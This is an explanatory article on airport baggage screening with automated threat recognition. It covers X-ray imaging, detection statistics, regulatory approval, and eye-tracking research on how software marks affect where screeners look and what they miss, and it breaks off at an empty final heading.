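# Eye tracking of airport baggage screeners using automated threat recognition

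## What does a baggage screener see, and what does the software add?

Airports X-ray the bags that passengers take into the cabin, and security officers called screeners search the images for bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. On a growing number of machines, software called automated threat recognition also examines the image. When it detects a possible threat, it signals an alarm and usually marks the suspected area with a frame or highlight. A human usually still decides what happens to the bag. Researchers want to know what people do with the rest of the image once the software has marked an area. Some use an eye tracker, a camera system that records where on the screen a person looks. Others infer where people's attention went from which threats they find and miss.

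### The image and the decision

An X-ray image of a bag is a kind of shadow. The machine sends a beam through the bag, and detectors on the far side measure how much of it is left. If the beam starts with intensity I₀ and crosses a thickness x of some material, the remaining intensity is

$$I = I_0 e^{-\mu x},$$

where μ depends on the material. Thick or dense things let little through. Akcay and Breckon (2020), in *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, a survey of the computing side of the field, describe how modern machines get from there to colour. They measure the bag at more than one X-ray energy, estimate density and effective atomic number from the differences, and look up a colour for each combination. On the Rapiscan scanner that Liang, Sigman and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening*, used for a prototype, organic material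 comes out orange, metal blue, and anything in between green. So the colours on the screen tell the screener roughly what a thing is made of, and nothing about what colour it is.

In a flat X-ray image, everything along the path of the beam lands on the same spot, so shoes, chargers and books appear stacked on top of one another. Many scanners therefore take two views at right angles. Computed tomography (CT) scanners spin around the bag and take hundreds of images at slightly different angles, from which a computer builds a three-dimensional picture (Smiths Detection, *Next major advance in checkpoint security*). Officers can rotate that picture on the screen, according to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2023). The agency began a programme in 2017 to replace more than 2,000 flat-image machines with CT scanners, according to the inspector general of its parent department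 (DHS OIG, 2021).

A screener has seconds to inspect the X-ray image of each bag. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes the job as a visual search for anything suspicious, followed by a decision about whether the bag is harmless or might contain something prohibited. Bags judged harmless go back to their owners. Suspicious bags go to secondary search, where officers typically test them for traces of explosives and search them by hand. Screeners have to look for many different kinds of items, and nearly every bag contains none of them.

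### What the software marks

Two kinds of automated threat recognition matter at the checkpoint, and they use different properties of the image. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) identifies threats by their material. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires explosives detection equipment to recognise specified quantities of explosive or chemical material whatever its shape, position or orientation. The equipment must also alarm when an item in the bag prevents this check, so an EDSCB alarm does not always mean that the machine has detected explosives.

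An automated prohibited item detection system (APIDS) marks objects such as guns and knives, which it recognises mainly by shape. CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security, collected information from ten suppliers for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). Essentially all of their systems could detect guns, knives and other sharp objects, and most suppliers' systems could also detect gun parts, ammunition or tools. The systems usually mark an item with a coloured box on the screener's screen. On three-dimensional images some can tint the object instead, and some add a sound. Most can name the category of the suspected item, though many have this switched off in daily use.

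The prototype that Liang and colleagues built with TSA funding is dated in its performance, but it clearly shows how a program learns to draw boxes around threats. People first packed real prohibited items in bags, scanned them, and drew a tight box by hand around each threat in nearly 14,000 images, labelling it by class: firearm, sharp, blunt weapon or liquid. A neural network then learned to reproduce those boxes and labels. In the more accurate of the two designs the team tried, the network first lays reference boxes of many sizes over the whole image and scores how likely each is to contain an object. The best-scoring boxes go to a second stage, which assigns a class, adjusts the edges and gives a final confidence score. Another step removes duplicates. Even the slowest version took less than a second per scan.

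The software shows the screener only the boxes that score above a threshold someone has set. Lowering the threshold makes the software mark more real threats, but also more toothbrushes and umbrella handles. CASRA found that most suppliers do not display the score by default, so a box that barely cleared the threshold looks the same as one with a very high score. Screeners then have to judge how reliable a mark is from their experience with earlier ones.

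Liang and colleagues left the scanner's own explosives software running and added their boxes on top of its output. An image can therefore carry marks from both kinds of software, and a bag with no box around a gun may still have a highlight around a bar of organic material.

### Four outcomes, and two very different misses

When the software checks a whole bag, there are four possible outcomes. If the bag contains a threat, an alarm is a correct alarm, or hit, and no alarm is a miss. If the bag is harmless, an alarm is an automation false alarm and no alarm is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of threat bags that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that do.

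In a hypothetical set of 10,000 bags, 1% contain explosives. The software has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%.

| | Software alarms | Software stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag contains explosives | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Bag is harmless | 693 | 9,207 | 9,900 |
| Total | 768 | 9,232 | 10,000 |

Of the 768 alarms, 75 are correct, which gives a positive predictive value (called precision in the engineering literature) of just under 10%. A screener who works with this software will find that nine in ten marks surround something harmless, even though the software detects three quarters of the explosives and does not mark 93% of harmless bags. These detection rates are the sort of figures suppliers advertise.

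Of the 9,232 bags without an alarm, 25 contain explosives, or about one in 370, compared with one in 100 among all bags. The absence of an alarm is therefore good evidence that a bag is harmless, and a screener has reason to relax a little when the software marks nothing.

The table is incomplete because it counts bags, while a screener looks at places within a bag. If the software overlooks a bomb and marks nothing, the error is a silent miss, and on the screen it looks exactly like one of the 9,207 correct rejections. If the software overlooks the bomb but marks a harmless object in the same bag, the error is a miscue, and it directs the screener to the wrong place. In both cases the bomb is an unmarked threat. But a tally of bags and alarms would count the miscue as a correct alarm, since the bag contained a threat and the software went off.

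Engineers avoid this mistake by scoring boxes instead of bags. Liang and colleagues divide the area shared by the software's box and the hand-drawn box by the total area the two cover. They count a detection as correct only if the result exceeds a set value, such as 0.5, and the label is right. Airport alarm statistics may be less strict. When the software marks a harmless item and misses a threat in the same bag, the consequences depend on procedure. If the decision is automated, every alarmed bag goes to secondary search, where an officer may find the threat anyway. With on-screen alarm resolution, the screener may inspect the mark, rightly dismiss it, and clear the bag with the threat still inside.

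Miscues should be much less common than silent misses. In the worked example, about 7% of the 25 missed bags, roughly two, would be miscues, and the other 23 would be silent misses. This assumes that all 75 correct alarms marked the explosives and that the software marks harmless objects as often in threat bags as in other bags. The estimate is rough because a crowded bag could plausibly make the software more likely both to miss an explosive and to mark a harmless object, and a second program on the same machine adds false marks of its own.

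### Separating skill from suspicion

Hit rates alone are a poor way to compare screeners, software, or the two together, because anyone can reach 100% by sending every bag to secondary search. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, handles this by splitting performance into two parts.

The theory treats every inspection as ending in a single quantity of evidence for a threat. Harmless bags produce a bell curve of evidence values, and threat bags produce a second bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap, which is why errors are unavoidable. The observer sets a bar, called the response criterion, and answers "threat" whenever the evidence exceeds it. The distance between the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, is sensitivity, written d′:

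$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive, and lower ones negative. For the software in the example, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.07) is −1.48, so d′ is 2.15. The detector's threshold plays the part of the criterion. If the two curves stay where they are and only the threshold moves, the same software produces results like these on the same 10,000 bags:

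| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| 7% | 75% | 75 | 693 | 10% |
| 19% | 90% | 90 | 1,906 | 4.5% |

All three rows have a d′ of 2.15, but to a screener they would feel like three different products. In the first row, an alarm is worth taking seriously, but the software leaves most explosives unmarked. In the last row, it marks nearly all explosives, but also about one in five harmless bags.

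d′ can be misleading for human screeners because its formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. This affects how to read much of the research on marks. Sterchi and colleagues tested the assumption on certified screeners, who worked without any marks. In the first experiment, 31 screeners inspected simulated bag images, sometimes deciding as they normally would and sometimes under an instruction to answer "threat" more liberally. d′ fell under that instruction, although a good measure of ability should not change when only the willingness to answer "threat" changes. This result and a second experiment, in which 124 officers rated their confidence, suggested that the curve for threat bags is about twice as wide as the one for harmless bags, perhaps because some threats are easier to see than others.

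They recommend that researchers also report a measure that allows for this,

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(\text{hit rate}) - s\,z(\text{false-alarm rate})\bigr],$$

with s, the ratio of the two widths, set to 0.5. The size of the problem is easy to underrate. Imagine a screener with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, who then becomes more suspicious and sends 20% of harmless bags to secondary search. With s at 0.5 the hit rate rises to about 84%, and d′ drops from 2.15 to 1.83. Nothing has happened to the screener's eyesight or skill. So when a study finds that marks raised or lowered d′, it is worth checking the hit and false-alarm rates behind the figure before concluding that people saw any better or worse.

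### Rare threats and fictional ones

Threats are rarer in practice than the 1% in the example. Liang and colleagues cite 4,239 firearms found in carry-on bags in the United States in 2018, or about twelve a day for the whole country. More than four fifths were loaded. Bombs are far rarer. If one bag in 100,000 contained explosives, the software in the example would produce about 9,300 false alarms for each correct one, even though its hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′ would be unchanged.

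Real threats are rare, so screeners get almost no practice or feedback on them, and this rarity also makes people less inclined to report one. Airports respond with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards whether they caught it. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The fictional threats are also used to test screeners continually. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate drops below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

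At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. That figure probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch. When 51 working screeners rated 600 of the airport's projected images, about a third came out as unrealistic in some way, for instance because an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun was where nobody would put one. The flaws were mostly in images of loose items in trays, and only 8% of the images of actual bags had one. A screener who learns to spot bad image editing will catch more projected threats without being any better at finding real weapons. The ratings came with no record of gaze, so they cannot show how often screeners use such clues on the job.

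The same caution applies to figures for the software. The suppliers who gave CASRA numbers in 2023 mostly reported hit rates above 80%, often above 90%, and false-alarm rates between nearly zero and 10%. Each supplier had tested on its own set of items. CASRA treats the numbers as only a rough estimate, and the products have changed since.

### Where the software is in use

EDSCB is established technology. The European Civil Aviation Conference's register of approved configurations (ECAC, 2026) is 32 pages long and has entries from as early as 2017. The equivalent register for APIDS, updated on 28 July (ECAC, 2026), is two pages long and lists two developers. ECAC added SeeTrue's software for Analogic and Rapiscan CT scanners in January 2026, and Smiths Detection's software for the company's own CT scanner in April. Both meet Standard 1, the lowest of three European standards. The detailed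 requirements are in a Commission decision that is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the hit rates required of these systems with those in published experiments.

ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* is a laboratory testing programme, and ECAC stresses that each country's aviation security authority still decides whether to approve a machine on the register. Equipment that passes becomes eligible for the "EU Stamp", which airports in the EU generally need, at least in pending form, before they install new software of this kind. The TSA joined the programme in June 2025. The TSA's own detection standards specify which items a technology must detect, the minimum hit rate and the maximum false-alarm rate, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the auditors of the US Congress.

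Frankfurt Airport has the largest recorded deployment of APIDS in Europe. Fraport, the airport's operator, announced in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that the software is on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals; Passenger Terminal Today dates the news to 22 January 2026. Checkpoint staff make the final decision. The rollout relied on a national certificate and came before the Smiths Detection system appeared on the European register. Dharma (2025), in *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints*, reports that the German Federal Police tested the software against the EU's Standard 1 and some additional requirements of its own. The Dutch authorities have also approved SeeTrue's software for one CT scanner, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

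HSToday's *SeeTrue’s AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification* reports that SeeTrue's software went into US lanes for pre-vetted passengers, first at Indianapolis in May 2026 and then at several airports in World Cup host cities. Smiths Detection announced a TSA certificate for its own software in August, according to Airport Improvement's *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (2026). Canada is at an earlier stage. *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), from CATSA, the country's screening authority, describes data collection with APIDS on a flat-image scanner at Toronto Pearson and laboratory tests of a CT version, which does not yet have an airport trial arranged. China was running pilots in mid-2025 and setting up a system to evaluate the algorithms, according to ICAO's *Research and Application of Advanced Technical Means* (2025),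 a Chinese paper for a regional meeting of aviation authorities.

These deployments differ in which images the screener sees. Usually, a screener looks at every image, and the software marks some of them. In alarm-only viewing, the screener sees an image only if the software has alarmed on it. Canada is testing its CT system this way, and Smiths Detection advertises its European approval as clearing the way for it. European law already leaves room for alarm-only viewing. For bags that go through explosives detection equipment, the 2023 regulation requires that either a screener view each image or APIDS analyse it. For ordinary X-ray machines, a screener must still view every image.

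How much of this happens today is less clear. An older Smiths Detection page lists alarm-only viewing under the future Standard 3, with screeners also seeing a random 10% of images, whereas the company's newer statement uses the phrase for Standard 1. Fraport says its system helps staff who analyse images, but doesn't say whether they still look at unmarked ones. If screeners view every image, they could still find any of the 23 bombs that the software misses without raising an alarm in the worked example. Under alarm-only viewing with random checks of one image in ten, they would see only about two of those 23 images.

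## How can eye tracking show why a threat was missed?

When a screener clears a bag that contains a bomb, the wrong answer doesn't show why the bomb was missed. The screener may never have looked at that part of the image, or may have looked straight at the bomb and taken it for a radio. Asking the screener afterwards is not much use, because people are bad at knowing where they have looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places they thought they had looked at. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

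Eye tracking is valuable for research on marks mainly because it can tell the two kinds of miss apart. A frame around a harmless charger might keep a screener from looking at the rest of the bag, where the bomb is. Or the screener might look at the bomb but dismiss it because the software has not marked it. So far, most gaze research on baggage has used images without marks. CASRA's *June 2025 experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announces a comparison with and without the software, but gives no results yet.

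### From gaze samples to fixations

The tracker estimates where on the screen the eyes point, typically 60 to 250 times a second in this field. Each estimate, called a sample, consists of a time and a pair of coordinates. When people look at a still picture, their eyes rest on one spot, usually for 150 to 300 milliseconds, and then jump to another. The rests are called fixations. The jumps are called saccades, and people take in very little during them. A program has to identify the fixations in the samples before anyone can count them.

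Kleberg, Hallman and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the kollaR package*, describe two common rules for sorting gaze samples into fixations and saccades. A dispersion rule groups consecutive samples into one fixation as long as they stay close together, for instance within 1° of their shared centre. Degrees here are angles at the eye, and 1° is about 1 cm on a screen 60 cm away. A velocity rule labels gaze as a saccade, or jump, when it moves faster than a threshold, usually between 20° and 40° per second, and labels whatever lies between saccades as a fixation. Programs often also merge fixations that nearly touch and discard very short ones, such as those under 60 milliseconds.

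These settings can change a study's conclusion. A long minimum duration excludes a quick glance at a knife from the data, so the knife is recorded as never looked at.

Eye trackers also make errors in locating a person's gaze. Kierzkowski, Kisiel and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items*, asked 30 people to look at markers in 170 places on a pair of 19-inch monitors, arranged like a screener's workstation. The average error ranged from 41 to 106 pixels depending on the marker's position, or roughly 1 to 2.5 cm. Single readings were off by up to 175 pixels, and some prohibited items are smaller than that on screen. A tracker with errors this large would sometimes record a person as looking beside a knife when they were looking directly at it.

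### Drawing a region around the threat

To find out whether someone looked at a threat, researchers draw a region around it and check which fixations fall inside. In a study of marks, they would also draw a region around each mark and count the remaining area separately. They usually add a margin to each region because trackers are imprecise and people can identify an object without looking at its exact centre.

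The margin varies between studies. Liu, Gale and colleagues widened the outline of each threat by 1° in *Is that a gun?*, a study of untrained people searching bags. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) counted any fixation inside or within 2° of the smallest rectangle that fits around the knife. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) used about 1.1° in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays. *A toolkit for wide-screen dynamic area of interest measurements* recommends 1° to 1.5° but warns that a wider margin picks up fixations on something else.

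This is a problem in a crowded bag. If the software marks a charger lying next to a knife, a 2° margin around the knife may take in part of the charger. A screener who inspected only the mark would then count as having looked at the knife. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, complain that many papers describe their regions in too little detail for anyone to repeat the analysis.

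The fixations and regions are enough to calculate three measures. Time to first fixation is the time from when the image appears until gaze first enters the region. Dwell time is the total time gaze spends in the region, over all visits. (Some researchers use "dwell time" for a single visit and "total dwell time" for the sum, as *The area-of-interest problem in eyetracking research* does.) The share of threats never fixated is the fraction of threats in the test whose region received no fixation.

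Time to first fixation can be measured only for threats that screeners looked at. If marks made screeners skip the hardest threats, those threats would drop out of the average, and search could look faster than it was. Studies should always report this measure with the share of threats that were never fixated.

### How coverage depends on an assumption

Coverage is meant to capture how much of the bag a person inspected, and it takes a few steps to compute. Divide the image of the bag into small cells. Choose a radius r for the useful field of view, the area around a fixation within which a person could notice a target. For each cell, measure the distance from its centre to the nearest fixation, and count the cell as covered if that distance is no more than r. Then divide:

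$$C(r) = \frac{\text{number of cells within } r \text{ of a fixation}}{\text{number of cells in the bag}}$$

The fraction of the bag counted as covered depends heavily on the radius r. Suppose a bag is 15° wide and 12° high (180 square degrees), about the size of the larger bags in McCarley and colleagues' experiment, and a person makes six evenly spaced fixations in two rows of three. With a radius of 2.5°, each fixation covers a circle of π × 2.5² = 19.6 square degrees. The six circles don't overlap, so together they cover 118 square degrees, or 65% of the bag. Halving the radius cuts the coverage to a quarter of that, about 16%. With a radius of 3.5°, the circles overlap and leave only small gaps.

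| Assumed radius | Coverage from the same six fixations |
|---|---|
| 1.25° | 16% |
| 2.5° | 65% |
| 3.5° | 98% |

All three radii come from published work. Wu and Wolfe cite an estimate of 3.5° for faint nodules, the small round spots in the lung that can be early cancers. They also cite an experiment with 300-millisecond exposures in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5° from fixation. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* notes that studies of flat medical images have used a diameter of 5°, which is a radius of 2.5°, but it adopts half that because the useful field shrinks as images get more complex and novices may take in less at a glance than experts. Images of packed bags are very cluttered, so the smaller values seem more plausible for baggage, though people will notice a large pistol further from fixation than a small blade.

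A statement such as "the screener inspected 65% of the bag" therefore means little by itself. Comparisons are safer. Wu and Wolfe consider it reasonable to say that people looked at more of an image under one condition than another, unless the useful field of view might have changed. Researchers studying marks mostly want such comparisons, but the exception may apply to them, because a bright frame could conceivably narrow what people notice around each fixation, and a calculation with a fixed radius would not account for that.

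Studies also define coverage differently. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every cell that the gaze path crossed, with a margin around it. This includes areas the eyes only passed over, so it gives a higher figure than counting fixations alone.

Higher coverage is also not always better. Expert radiologists tend to look at less of an image than novices do, because they know where abnormalities are unlikely to be. Wu and Wolfe cite a study of lung scans in which radiologists searched an average of about 26% of the lung tissue, but that area contained 75% of the nodules. Screeners have much less prior knowledge to guide their search, because a knife can be anywhere in a bag and bags vary widely. They can use colour to skip some areas, such as pale or green ones, but low coverage is probably more worrying in a bag scan than in a lung scan.

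### Three kinds of miss

In the 1970s, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians looking for nodules in chest X-rays, and sorted the misses by where and how long the clinicians had looked. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes three types of miss. A miss was a search error if the clinician's gaze never came near the nodule. It was a recognition error if gaze came within 2.8° of the nodule but for less than 600 milliseconds, meaning that the clinician had failed to pick the nodule out from its background. It was a decision error if gaze was that close for more than 600 milliseconds, meaning that the clinician had noticed something and judged it harmless.

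About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the clinicians had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

The 600-millisecond boundary is the weak part of this scheme. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, so a single cut-off may sort some misses wrongly. In *Is that a gun?*, ten untrained people searched 50 baggage images for as long as they liked, and spent an average of 5.9 seconds looking at the threats they missed and 5.8 seconds at the ones they found. By the radiologists' rule, most of those misses would presumably be decision errors, but someone who has never seen an X-ray of a bomb can look at one for six seconds without recognising it.

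The same experiment included four guns, two seen from the side and two end-on. People made one error in 20 decisions on the side views and eight in 20 on the end-on views. They looked at improvised bombs sooner than at guns and knives, after 0.8 seconds instead of 1.7, and for longer, but this does not mean they recognized the bombs.

It is safer to rely on the distinction between threats that people looked at and threats they did not. This distinction depends on the margin around the threat and on the eye tracker, but it doesn't require a theory about what the person was thinking.

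### The same hit rate for different reasons

If people find a threat only by looking at it, the hit rate is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{hit}) = F \times R$$

F is the chance that a person fixates the threat, and R is the chance that they recognise it once they have fixated it. Two imaginary screeners, Anna and Ben, both have a hit rate of 70%:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fixating a threat (F) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
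| Chance of recognising it once fixated (R) | 0.875 | 0.737 |
| Hit rate (F × R) | 70% | 70% |
| Threats never fixated, per 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Threats fixated but not recognised, per 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Hit rate if F rose to 1 | 87.5% | 73.7% |
| Hit rate if R rose to 1 | 80% | 95% |

Anna and Ben need different help, but an airport that looks only at hit rates would probably send them on the same course. Anna doesn't look at a fifth of the threats, so training her to recognise more bombs could not raise her hit rate above 80%. She needs to inspect more of each image, which might take more time per bag or a more orderly search. Ben already looks almost everywhere, so more time to search would raise his hit rate by four percentage points at most. He needs practice with images of threats, or clearer images.

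The last two rows are idealised because they assume that the threats Anna skips are as easy to recognise as the ones she looks at. The skipped threats may well be harder. Like any hit rate, R also rises if Ben merely becomes more suspicious, so a study that reports a rise in R should report false alarms too.

Ben's problem may also be easier to fix than Anna's. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) reports six experiments that gave searchers feedback about their own eye movements and found no reliable benefit. But Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists performed better with a different kind of feedback, which drew their attention to spots where their gaze had lingered without leading to a report. Such feedback can only help with threats the searcher has already looked at.

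### What practice improves

McCarley and colleagues measured all these quantities for baggage searches. Their 16 participants were young adults, not screeners. Each completed five sessions of 300 X-ray images, 60 of which contained a knife, and learned after every image whether they had been right. They searched for the same four knives in the first four sessions and for new knives in the fifth.

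| | Session 1 | Session 4 | Session 5 (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives fixated | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Hit rate when they fixated the knife | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Hit rate when they did not | 54% | 61% | 56% |
| Overall hit rate | 71% | 80% | 76% |

The third row is a surprise for anyone who has just learned the formula. People found more than half of the knives they never fixated. They weren't guessing, since they raised a false alarm on only about 5% of harmless bags. Some of the knives were over 6° long, and people evidently noticed them from the corner of the eye. The full equation needs another term:

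$$P(\text{hit}) = F R + (1 - F)\,U,$$

where U is the hit rate for threats that people did not fixate. For the first session this gives 0.69 × 0.77 + 0.31 × 0.54 = 0.70, close to the measured 71%. F × R alone would give 53%. The short formula is a fair approximation only for threats that are small or well camouflaged enough that people have to look at them.

Practice raised the overall hit rate from 71% to 80%. Nearly all of the gain came from recognition. The share of knives that people fixated did not increase, although their eyes reached a knife after an average of two jumps, down from almost three. The hit rate for fixated knives fell from 89% to 85% with the new set, so part of the recognition skill was specific to the four familiar knives.

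McCarley and colleagues conclude that training should target recognition rather than scanning, but their data also suggest that participants may have missed some knives by searching too quickly. In the first session, 54% of the misses were knives that people had looked at and failed to recognise. By the fourth session this had fallen to 38%, so most of the remaining misses were knives they had never looked at, and practice had not reduced those misses. Participants, who were told to use no more time than they needed, took 3.9 seconds to clear a harmless bag in the first session and 2.1 in the fourth. The experiment cannot show whether they would have fixated more of the knives if they had kept searching for as long as they did at the start.

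Working screeners seem to have the same advantage in recognition. Liu, Gale and Song (2007), in *Detection of terrorist threats in air passenger luggage*, tracked the eyes of screeners and novices at Loughborough University as they searched 30 images for guns, knives and improvised bombs. The screeners looked at the threats sooner, and once they had fixated a threat they were more likely to report it. In both groups, most missed bombs were due to errors of interpretation, in which people looked at the bomb without realising what it was. Experience did not affect which features of the image drew the first look.

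Jin, Cai and Hong, in *Visual Search in Airport-Security Screening*, found that three screeners searched ten images more systematically than four students did. This suggests that experience may improve scanning, but they warn that the results might be due to chance.

### What makes search harder

Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, reviewed fifteen years of this research, most of it from the laboratory. They divide failures into those of guidance, where the person looks at the threat late or never, and those of decision, where the person looks at it but misjudges it. These correspond roughly to F and R. They too find that training improves the identification of threats more than it improves guidance, and that the gain is largest for improvised bombs, which people know least about before training.

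Both F and R fall when targets are rare. When only a few images in a hundred contain a target, people fixate fewer objects before giving up, reach the target later, and are less likely to recognise it when they do. McCarley and colleagues put a knife in one in five bags. Threats are far rarer at a checkpoint, so F and R are probably both lower there for comparable items, although the fictional threats that airports project into images offset some of this.

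Searching for more than one kind of target also wastes fixations, and screeners have to look for both orange explosives and blue or black weapons. In experiments, people searching for two colours at once looked at many objects that matched neither, but they mostly avoided such objects when searching for a single colour. Donnelly and colleagues note that screeners often have only around six seconds per image, so wasted fixations use up time they need to find a threat.

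In experiments, when objects overlapped more, people more often failed to fixate the target and more often misjudged it when they did. They took especially long with transparent objects, like those in an X-ray image, because they had to work out which lines belonged to which object. Placing the objects at different depths helped, so the 3D images from CT scanners may also help.

### Screeners at work

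Screeners at a checkpoint have more options than laboratory participants, who sit alone and press one of two keys. Swann, Popovic and Wiredja (2024), in *Visual inspection problem-solving strategies at different experience levels*, studied how screeners deal with images they are unsure about. According to QUT (2024), the Australian university behind the study, the team recorded video and gaze from 39 professional screeners at work in an international airport. The screeners switched to other versions of the image to see an object better, or asked a colleague. Less experienced screeners did this more, and often passed the decision to someone else. Beginners took about six months to handle such problems the way experienced screeners do, longer than they took to learn to search.

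This complicates R. A screener who stares at an object, changes the colours and calls a colleague over may detect a threat they would have missed in a laboratory. F and R are also hard to measure from field recordings, because nobody knows for certain which passengers' bags contain a threat. Researchers would have to use projected threats, which the machine inserts at known positions.

A screener can score a hit without identifying the threat. When an X-ray machine tests a screener with a projected threat, the screener only has to press a button to report it, not point at it. Kierzkowski and colleagues asked ten new operators to mark the item they were reporting on 100 images, 30 of which contained a threat. The operators scored 255 hits out of a possible 300 by the usual count, but in 20 of those cases they had marked some other object. Excluding these cases lowered the average hit rate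 from 85% to 78%.

The error varied between operators. One scored 97% by the usual count but 83% when a hit required the right object. Another scored 93% both ways, so the correction reverses their ranking. A minimum hit rate based on the button alone could therefore pass the wrong operators.

These ten operators revealed their errors by marking objects, so the result did not depend on gaze. The team wants to use an eye tracker in future to check whether an operator was looking at the threat when they raised the alarm, but the errors it measured in its tracker make that difficult for small items. It will be even harder to tell whether screeners found the threat when software marks the image. If a miscue leads a screener to send a bag with an unmarked bomb to secondary search, the button press counts as a hit even though neither the software nor the screener found the bomb.

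### What gaze cannot show

A fixation shows where the eyes pointed, but not necessarily what the person was attending to. Attention moves faster than the eyes and can shift to another part of the image while they stay still, which is how participants in McCarley and colleagues' study could find some knives without fixating them. People can also look directly at something without noticing it. In a study that Wu and Wolfe describe, researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it while searching for nodules, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average. Similarly, a long look at a bomb doesn't prove that the screener considered it a possible bomb.

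Fixations are also ambiguous when objects overlap in a flat X-ray image. If a knife lies under a laptop, a fixation there falls on both, and eye tracking cannot show which one the screener was trying to identify. On machines that show two views, the threat appears in each, so researchers have to decide whether a fixation on it in either view counts as looking at the threat, even if the knife is recognisable in only one.

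CT makes every measure harder. When a person scrolls through slices, the tracker records only where on the screen they looked, so the computer also has to record which slice was showing. When a screener rotates a bag, the threat moves across the screen, changes shape and disappears behind other things, so the region marked around it has to move with it, frame by frame. Coverage becomes a share of a volume, and computing it requires an assumption about how much depth a person takes in at a glance. Wu and Wolfe report that very few measurements of this exist, even for medical scans.

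CT may also change how common each kind of miss is. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are the most common kind in chest X-rays, but one study of lung CT found relatively few of them. Objects don't overlap in CT slices, so people can more easily identify what they have found, but they have much more to look through. Some radiologists keep their eyes on one area while scrolling quickly through the slices, and others look widely across each slice while moving slowly in depth. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* gives search-error figures of 30% for the fast scrollers and 60% for the others. If CT has a similar effect on baggage screening, R should improve and a larger share of the remaining misses should come from threats that nobody looked at.

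## Do marks draw the eyes away from the rest of the image?

Marks draw the eyes to the marked spot, often within the first second. It is harder to tell whether people then inspect less of the rest of the image, because the answer depends a good deal on who is looking and also on how researchers calculate coverage. The best-known experiment used untrained people searching for letters. Later studies tracked the eyes of radiologists and of people checking chocolate bars. Nobody appears to have published gaze data from airport screeners working with marks.

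### Letters in noise

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers as they looked for a letter in cloudy, computer-generated noise. CAD is radiologists' term for software that marks suspicious areas. Some observers searched with CAD marks on 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors (the items they had to reject), while others searched without marks.

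In the first experiment the targets were hard to find. Observers with marks found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones, while observers without marks found about 81%. Because three quarters of the targets had a mark, the overall hit rate with marks was

$$0.75 \times 97\% + 0.25 \times 56\% \approx 87\%.$$

Judged by that total, the marks helped: hits rose by six percentage points. But people missed 44% of the unmarked targets, compared with 19% when there were no marks at all. If the hit rates for marked and unmarked targets stayed the same, the overall benefit would disappear once the software marked fewer than about 61% of the targets. (They probably wouldn't stay the same, since people lean less on software that is often wrong.)

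An unmarked target could appear with or without a marked distractor elsewhere in the display, so the 56% covers both silent misses and miscues.

Observers first fixated marked targets after an average of 530 milliseconds and unmarked ones after 1,918. They were also more likely to never look at a target if it was unmarked. Total search time did not change, so the time people spent on marks must have reduced the time they spent on something else. Search time may have stayed the same because people give each image a roughly fixed amount of time, but other explanations are possible.

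In the second experiment, the targets were easy to find but hard to tell apart from the distractors, and the marks served as a second opinion on what an item was. This time people had no significant difficulty with unmarked targets, but they also got no benefit from the marks. This fits the division of the hit rate into F, the chance of fixating a target, and R, the chance of recognising it once fixated. If a target stands out, F is close to 1 whatever the software marks, so a mark elsewhere can't do much harm.

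### Did they really search less?

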